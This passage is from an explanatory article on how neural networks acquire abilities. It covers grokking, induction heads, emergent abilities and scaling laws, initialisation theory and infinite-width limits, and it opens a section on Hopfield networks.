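*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different circuits for the same addition task. But waves also appear outside small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures, and the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama are also periodic.

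#### What changes before the test accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before the visible jump:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five important frequencies in the output, and shows how well the network would do with the new algorithm alone.
- Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training questions. It shows how well the network would do by memory alone.

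These measures divide training into three periods:

| Passes through the data | Ordinary loss | Progress measures | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | The network memorises its examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | The rotation circuit forms |
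| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | The memorised answers disappear |

Most of the circuit therefore forms while the ordinary curves show no sign of it. The network doesn't yet answer new questions well, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in its summary of the work, attributes to "noise" from the memorised solution. Accuracy jumps when that noise disappears.

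The main cause of grokking seems to be weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than one general rule, so weight decay gradually favours the rule. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and did not happen without it or a similar constraint. With enough training examples, training and test loss fell together, so a network can learn a general rule without a sudden jump.

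The progress measures are less useful as an early warning. The researchers needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies to track, and they say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come. The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the number of dominant frequencies is a good indicator for addition, while the balance between sines and cosines works better for multiplication.

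### How two attention heads learn to copy

Language models provide a less artificial example. An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer. It compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, they work as follows (treating each word as one token):

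1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer has copied in information about the previous token, so this position now carries the information "comes after Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a position that comes after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and makes that word more likely to be next.

The later head is the induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it can't be a memorised list of common phrases. Like the weights a and b, each head is of little use for this purpose until the other has developed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer with a minimal copying task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three dimensions account for the emergence of the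 induction head.

#### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, which has far more context before it. The difference was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and roughly 0.4 from about 5 billion tokens on. This means that the probability the models typically gave to the correct 500th token rose from at most 1.16 times the probability they gave to the correct 50th token to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed between these two points in training, and the overall loss fell faster then than just before or after, which appears as a small bump in the loss curve.

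The change was visible in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". They made this mistake because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier, which is how an induction head would cause it.

The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, because models might have learned at this point to combine layers in general, which would have made other mechanisms possible too. The researchers therefore changed the design so that a head could match a position by the token before it, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, which they normally never do, and models with more layers improved earlier. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small models and found that, in those with only attention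 layers, almost all of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They had no such experiments for their large models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

#### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on how much text the model receives per update. If B is the number of texts in each update and C is their length in tokens, the number of updates before induction heads appear is about

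574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts that the heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such texts per update, it predicts about 780 updates, but these contain 407 million tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The heads never formed in training on texts of 16 tokens or fewer, presumably because such short texts seldom repeat a pair of words.

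Muşat and colleagues found that the time needed grows with the square of the text's length, which looks like the opposite result. This is probably because a longer text mainly makes the search harder in their minimal task, while in ordinary training it also contains more repetitions to learn from. Unlike the measures for grokking, the formula doesn't require a finished network, but it predicts only when one known mechanism will appear and would not reveal an unknown one.

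#### Tests in larger models

Later experiments confirm that induction heads cause copying in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B could still detect the target patterns with one induction head removed but largely lost this ability when more than three were removed.

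Induction heads work together with other heads and with the neurons in MLP layers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated from the weights how well each head's output matches what later heads read, then sorted the heads into groups. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the outputs of the five known induction heads removed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy random sequences, while freezing the group of 30 that contained them removed 94.7%. Freezing random sets of 30 heads removed a median of 1.9%. Most of the other 25 heads in the group had almost no effect individually, so this is another case of redundancy. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head did at least about as much damage as removing the head.

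A model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, not induction heads. The output of a function-vector head represents the task as a whole, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Earlier studies had overestimated the role of induction heads, partly because some heads do both jobs, and partly because comparing how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens doesn't measure its success on a new task.

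The two mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but the reverse never occurred. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. They have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

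A model's architecture also affects what it learns. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared ordinary models of up to 3 billion parameters to models grown during training by duplicating layers and to models that ran the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models both depended more on induction heads, although function-vector heads remained important. In the grown models, most strong induction heads came from heads that already behaved this way before the duplication. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in copying mechanism. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. Induction heads therefore seem to form because training rewards copying, and fewer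 form when another component already does it.

### Patterns in the weights themselves

Training may also give the weights a large-scale structure that has little to do with any particular task. In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) propose a theory of how this happens in plain networks, where every neuron connects to all the neurons in the next layer. The theory assumes ReLU neurons, a single output, a squared-error loss, gradient descent, and random starting weights that are small and similar in size.

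For each neuron j, the theory considers its share of the total weight coming into its layer and its share of the total weight going out, ignoring signs. The product of the two shares is the neuron's connectivity, r_j. In a layer of 10 equal neurons, each has a tenth of both totals and a connectivity of 0.01. Early in training, the connectivity changes approximately as

dr_j/dt = r_j · (c_j − Σ c_i·√r_i)

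The sum runs over all neurons in the layer, and c_j is the influence of the neighbouring layers on neuron j. If all 10 neurons have c = 1, the sum is 10 × 0.1 = 1 and nothing changes. If one has c = 1.1 instead, the sum is 1.01, so that neuron grows at a rate of 0.09 while the other nine shrink at a rate of 0.01. A uniform layer is therefore unstable.

As in the two-weight network, a strong weight into a neuron speeds up the growth of the weights out of it. Strong neurons in one layer therefore become linked to strong neurons in the next, and the theory predicts channels of heavy connections running from input to output. Later in training, neighbouring layers should inhibit each other, making the channels alternately widen and narrow from layer to layer.

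De Jong and colleagues trained 500 small networks on each of four datasets: artificial clusters of points, handwritten digits, wine ratings and Californian house prices. The part of each network they examined had 10 hidden layers of roughly 10 neurons each. Channels appeared in all four cases, and their width alternated as predicted. When the starting weights varied more widely in size, the channels did not form, as the theory also predicts. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but the team used Adam, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

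It is less clear what the channels do. Networks with accuracies below 20% had none, but neither did some highly accurate networks. Channels are therefore not necessary for good performance, and the experiments don't show that they improve it. The main analysis also left out the less accurate half of the networks. The claim that channels are independent of the training data therefore means that similar channels form on different tasks, not that they form even when training fails.

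The researchers expect their results to extend to convolutional networks and perhaps to transformers, but they tested neither. A language model has thousands of neurons per layer, a different loss and a residual stream. Wang's measurements show that transformers develop some large-scale structure early in training. In two Pythia models, 61% to 84% of the relevant pairs of heads were more closely aligned than chance after the first thousand steps, compared with 2% to 3% at the start. But Wang measured links between attention heads, not the channels that the theory predicts.

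De Jong and colleagues also ask whether such structures could lead to entirely new capabilities in more complex systems, but their experiments give no example of this. Researchers can remove the rotation circuit or the induction heads and test the effect on the task each performs, but nobody has yet identified a task that depends on the channels.

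## How capabilities appear as models grow

Abilities can appear abruptly within a single training run. They also seem to appear abruptly across finished models of different sizes, with small models failing at a task and large ones succeeding. Discussions of such results often mix up three claims: that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, that scores on some tasks stay flat and then jump, and that nobody could have predicted the jump from the smaller models. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a jump may be predictable, and a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the score on a particular task.

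### What a scaling law leaves out

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When neither the data nor the training time held the models back, their loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion, so the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 5.9% to 9.3%. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss requires about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss also followed power laws in the amount of training text and computing power, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. These curves must flatten eventually, because no model could predict every word with certainty.

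The formula contains no individual weights, neurons or circuits. Its parameter count excludes the biases, which are too few to matter, and the token tables, because Kaplan and colleagues found a cleaner trend without them. The shape of the network also made little difference. A model with 6 layers and a residual stream 4,288 numbers wide came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2 XL's design, which has 48 layers and a stream 1,600 wide. If its MLPs had the usual width of four times the stream, the shallow model had about 103,000 neurons, a third of GPT-2 XL's 307,200. The law predicts a model's average performance without most of the detail about its neurons and weights, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model with a given loss can do.

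### The 2022 report

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. (This is a claim about scale, separate from the philosophical meanings of emergence.)

On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's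 PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

These thresholds are specific to the models of that period. GPT-3 and LaMDA learned arithmetic at very different sizes, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds. They also found that on six of the tasks, the loss was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet improved.

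### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this observation into a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-token answer, such as the digits of a long sum, only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the model gets credit with probability p^10.

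| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Increasing accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 raises the task score by only about 11 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by about 80. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would have about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong, and so would seem to have no ability.

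Marking multiple-choice questions right or wrong has a similar effect. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while its probability for the most likely wrong option stays at 0.32, the mark goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. Of the published emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% were scored by exact matching or right-or-wrong multiple choice. They also produced jumps in image networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

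They admit that errors are not really independent, and they don't claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is still real for a user who needs the whole sum to be right. Their argument mainly weakens the claim that such a rise is unpredictable, since anyone who measured per-token accuracy in smaller models could have predicted it.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

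Changing the metric does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. It measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Both measures are continuous, but like accuracy, they improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, by contrast, switching to the Brier score removed the jumps of LaMDA models on BIG-Bench tasks. Whether a jump remains after a change of metric therefore seems to depend on the task.

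The 2024 paper, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), proposes defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers some support, reporting that models trained on the same mixture of text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks performance gets worse as the loss falls.

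*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a demonstration that an ability can also look emergent when it combines several skills that each improve smoothly. If an answer requires five independent skills, their success rates multiply, so raising each from 60% to 90% raises the answer's accuracy from about 8% to 59%. If the answer is a single word, partial credit can't reveal this progress, because the skills operate inside the model.

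### Different results from the same size

Most scaling curves show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

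Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 0% or 90%, and the size at which the score jumps will depend partly on luck.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern. The most common score jumped, while the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually. However, successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. The researchers interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes, so a single run at each size would tend to overestimate the minimum. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers used a continuous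 measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model has not learned to answer in the required format. Part of the jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning the format rather than the subjects.

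The copies shared most of their starting weights, so this experiment only approximates independent training. It still shows that training loss does not fully determine how well a model does on MMLU questions, because the training losses formed a single smooth group while the losses on those questions formed two. This is compatible with *Small-Scale Experiments*, which found that models with equal loss have a similar distribution of abilities but did not find that any two of them have the same abilities.

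Larger models can also differ more from one another. In a test of how models turn English statements into questions, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

### What changes inside the model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even a sharp change under a good metric does not prove that a network has acquired a new mechanism. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for direct evidence of such a mechanism in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size and copies saved at many stages of each run.

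In one task, the model had to finish repeating a string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. When a small model fails only because it needs more training, the ability can seem to require a larger model. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

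Baherwani and colleagues compared the copies from just before and just after the rise:

1. They ran a prompt through the later copy and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gave to each earlier token.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier copy and forced one head at a time to use its later pattern, without changing any of the model's weights.
3. They selected the 16 heads that raised the probability of the right answer most and changed their patterns together.

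This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could already do much of the calculation, but its attention heads were not yet copying information from the right tokens. In artificial tasks where the researchers knew which tokens mattered, pushing attention towards those tokens removed the plateau in training almost entirely. Models with more attention heads learned faster, perhaps because each head gives training a separate chance to find a useful pattern. This may help explain why larger models gain such abilities sooner.

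The evidence covers only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. Different prompts for the same task shared more important heads than expected by chance, but the ability could appear at a different time for each prompt. Like the progress measures for grokking, the method needs a later copy of the network, so it can't forecast a jump.

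Other networks change more gradually inside, as the one that learned modular addition did. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly build up internal features before they suddenly master a task but, unlike the modular addition network, don't memorise their training examples first.

### How many jumps can produce a smooth curve

If models acquire individual skills abruptly, it is less obvious why their average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a network has either learned or not. The network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If each token depends on only one skill, the share of tokens that depend on the kth skill is

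p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The number ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 1, the first skill accounts for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the third for 7%.

Let the average loss on a token be b before the network learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. Once it has learned n skills, its overall loss is

L = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the part of the loss above a falls as a power law, N^−α. In the example with α = 1, 5.8% of tokens depend on a missing skill after the network has learned 10 skills, and 0.6% after it has learned 100. Learning a skill abruptly lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it, but the later skills affect so few tokens that the average loss looks smooth.

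Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss followed a power law. The mechanism therefore works when the data have the assumed structure.

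Showing that language has this structure is harder. The researchers measured a loss exponent of 0.083 in six Pythia models, after leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. If language has this structure, the frequencies of the skills should fall with a slope of −1.083 on a graph with logarithmic axes. To estimate these frequencies, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by gradient, the direction in which training on each token would push the weights. They expected tokens that use the same skill to have similar gradients.

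The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The predicted slope is within that uncertainty, but so are the slopes for all loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. The test is therefore weak, because doubling the number of parameters would remove 3% of the reducible loss if the exponent were 0.04 and 26% if it were 0.44.

The theory predicts the effect of training data less accurately. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 would imply a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained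 Language Model Pretraining* (2026) develops a version of the theory in which the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text together limit how many skills a model can learn.

Michaud and colleagues also found that predictions for most tokens improve at several model sizes. The theory can account for this if those tokens depend on several skills, but the researchers concede that it might be simpler to assume that the underlying learning is smooth. The differences between seeds also complicate the theory, because they suggest that frequency influences the order in which models learn skills but does not fully determine it.

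### Forecasting from smaller models

Forecasts of a particular ability often predict loss from computing power, then task score from loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews such methods, along with others that first identify the tasks on which forecasts work. It also notes that training after the main phase can bring out latent abilities. Models that used similar amounts of computing power can therefore perform very differently.

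Predicting a model's task scores from its loss is difficult because performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of fitting a fixed formula. The network learned from saved copies of public models. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, which use an S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

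This is accurate enough to be useful for predicting ordinary progress, but the average error can be small even when one prediction is far off. If the errors are in percentage points, missing by 1.1 points on 65 tasks and by 60 points on the remaining one would give the same average. The method also extrapolates from earlier results, so its average error doesn't show whether it could predict an ability that no earlier model had displayed.

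Researchers have suggested several ways to detect progress before it appears in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics and larger tests. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text. Fine-tuning may also help. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that some abilities appear in smaller models when researchers train them directly on the task. This suggests that small models sometimes have enough capacity but too few examples.

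Because results vary between seeds, Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should cover both the chance that a training run produces an ability and how well the model would perform if it did. Even a correct forecast of a 70% chance would leave the outcome for any one model uncertain, and repeating the largest training runs many times is too expensive. Testing a model during training only partly reduces this uncertainty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tests of earlier copies offer limited assurance about the final model if a hazardous ability can appear after a little more training.

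## Laws of large networks that ignore individual neurons

Researchers find scaling laws by measuring many models and fitting a curve. Other laws of large networks follow from the arithmetic of the neurons but don't refer to any particular neuron. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, because the average of a very large number of small, independent contributions hardly varies.

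### How strong a signal remains after many layers

The simplest of these laws describes a network before training, when its weights and biases are still random. Suppose each layer has n ReLU neurons. Every weight comes from a distribution with mean 0 and variance σw²/n, and every bias from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance σb². Dividing the weight variance by n keeps each neuron's weighted sum from growing with the layer's width.

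1. A neuron's summed input is z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b. It contains many independent random terms, none of which dominates, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian, with mean 0.
2. The variances of independent terms add up. The term wj·xj contributes (σw²/n)·xj², so the variance of z is σw² times the average of all the xj², plus σb².
3. Each xj is the ReLU of a summed input in the previous layer, which has variance q(l) and is equally likely to be positive or negative. ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so the average of xj² is q(l)/2.

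The variance in the next layer is therefore

q(l+1) = (σw²/2) · q(l) + σb²

In a wide layer, the average square across the neurons is very close to this variance, so the law describes a single network as well as the average over many random ones. Without biases, each layer just multiplies the variance by σw²/2:

| σw² | Factor per layer | After 20 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.003 | 3 × 10^−13 |
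| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 87 | 5 × 10^9 |

Biases can stop the variance from vanishing, but they don't preserve the information the signal carried. With σw² = 1.5 and σb² = 0.1, the variance q approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4 for every input. If two inputs start with variances of 1 and 2, their variances differ by only 0.003 after 20 layers.

### Predicting whether a network can train

Gradients pass backwards through the same weights, and their variance changes by the same factor if the layers have equal width. If σw² is too small, the gradients nearly vanish before they reach the first layers, so gradient descent barely changes those layers' weights.

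*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived the rule σw² = 2 for ReLU networks and compared it with an older method that amounts to σw² = 1, which halves the variance at every layer. A 30-layer image classifier learned with the new rule but stalled completely with the old one. A 22-layer classifier learned with both, but started sooner with the new rule. In a 14-layer network, the final error rates were almost identical, at 33.8% and 33.9%. The law therefore helps to predict whether training will start, but not how good the trained network will be.

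In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved the rule for the average signal and tested it on handwritten digits. Networks whose starting weights had the right variance learned quickly at first, and one with 100 layers started faster than one with 10, though the deeper networks were also wider. Small errors in the variance had large effects. Two popular software libraries cut off the random weights at two standard deviations, which removes about 23% of their variance. Over 100 layers, this would reduce the signal's variance to less than a hundred-billionth of its starting value.

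The average isn't enough in narrow networks, because the strength of the signal can fluctuate widely from layer to layer. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the size of these fluctuations depends exponentially on the sum of 1/n over the hidden layers, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. Two layers with 30 and 10 neurons contribute 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15, the same as two layers with 15 each. As the formula predicts, networks with these widths started training at about the same speed, whatever the order of the layers, while networks with 20 neurons in every layer started faster. The average of 30 and 10 is also 20, so the number of neurons doesn't explain the difference.

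A signal of the right strength can still lose the differences between inputs. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that random networks have an ordered phase, in which different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and a chaotic phase, in which similar inputs become less alike. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how many layers it takes for the gap between the correlation of two inputs and its final value to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). They then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on two sets of images, and found that networks could learn if they were no deeper than about six times the calculated number. They could not explain the factor of six, which didn't seem to depend on the images, the optimiser or the length of training.

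Their theory does not cover ReLU, but *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding formula. Even the best weight variance, σw² = 2, only slows the loss of differences between inputs. Two inputs whose signals start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.87 after 10 layers and 0.95 after 20.

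These calculations are for plain networks. A transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream and rescales it, so the simple recursion doesn't apply directly. Hanin and Rolnick found that networks with such additions avoid both problems, even when they are narrow, if the sum of the multipliers on the layers' contributions stays bounded.

### Networks with infinitely many neurons

The variance law covers only the starting point. To describe training as well, theorists consider what happens as the number of neurons in each layer approaches infinity. They use a quantity that measures how much training on one input, x′, changes the output for another, x:

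K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

Here f is the network's output, and the sum runs over all its weights and biases θ. In an ordinary network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which gave K its name, proves that in the infinite-width limit K does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that the random differences average out.

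If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the output then changes according to

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, xi) · (yi − f(xi))

where the sum runs over the training examples xi and yi is the right answer for each. Suppose there is only one example, x1, with K(x1, x1) = 1. The error on it shrinks as e^−t. If K(x, x1) = 0.5 for some other input, the output for that input moves half as far. The network's design determines K, so this equation describes the whole of training without any individual weights.

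#### Why a fixed kernel misses feature learning

K stays fixed because each neuron hardly has to change. Suppose 10,000 neurons feed into the output, and the network multiplies the sum of their contributions by 1/√10,000 = 0.01. To raise the output by 1, each neuron only has to raise its contribution by 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. As the width increases, the change per neuron approaches zero. The neurons therefore respond to the same patterns after training as they did when their weights were random, and the network learns only how to combine their responses. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

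If the multiplier is 1/10,000 instead, each neuron has to change its contribution by about 1. This scaling produces the rich regime, in which neurons learn to respond to new patterns even at infinite width. The theory still doesn't track individual neurons, because it needs only the distribution of weights across the population.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three, and showed both kinds of behaviour depending on its output multiplier. With a small multiplier, its neurons turned towards the directions of the three and clustered around them. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Lazy networks often need many more training examples. If the answer depends on only a few directions in the data, a rich network can find them and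 respond more strongly to them, whereas a lazy one is limited to the similarities between inputs that it had at the start.

The theory of the rich regime helps developers choose the learning rate, which is the size of the training steps. With ordinary settings, the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider. A scaling called the maximal update parameterisation keeps it nearly constant, so developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. But the theory applies strictly only to very wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works as well as it does in practice.

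#### Which regime real networks resemble

Language models acquire features such as induction heads during training, so the lazy limit can't describe their pretraining. The rich limit is closer, at least for easier tasks. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that on a simple image task, wide networks of different sizes had the same loss curves and even made the same predictions on individual test images throughout training. On ImageNet (a harder image task) and language modelling, the differences between widths grew as training continued. Averaging several narrow networks removed the random part of the difference, but the averaged networks still did worse than a single wide one.

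Fine-tuning may be different. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites recent evidence that language models are close to the lazy regime at this stage. This would fit Shone and Dunlap's conclusion that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions from pretraining.

Many theorists regard every practical network as an approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls this the discretisation hypothesis and says that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. Finding a benefit that only a finite network could provide would refute the hypothesis.

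### Memory in a Hopfield network

The laws so far described random weights or a whole population of neurons. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose weights can be calculated by hand, but whose memories exist only in the combination of many weights. This work contributed to his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Each of its N neurons is either +1 or −1, and every neuron connects to every other. To store p patterns, one sets the weight between neurons i and j to

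J_ij = (1/N) · (the sum of s_i · s_j over the p patterns)

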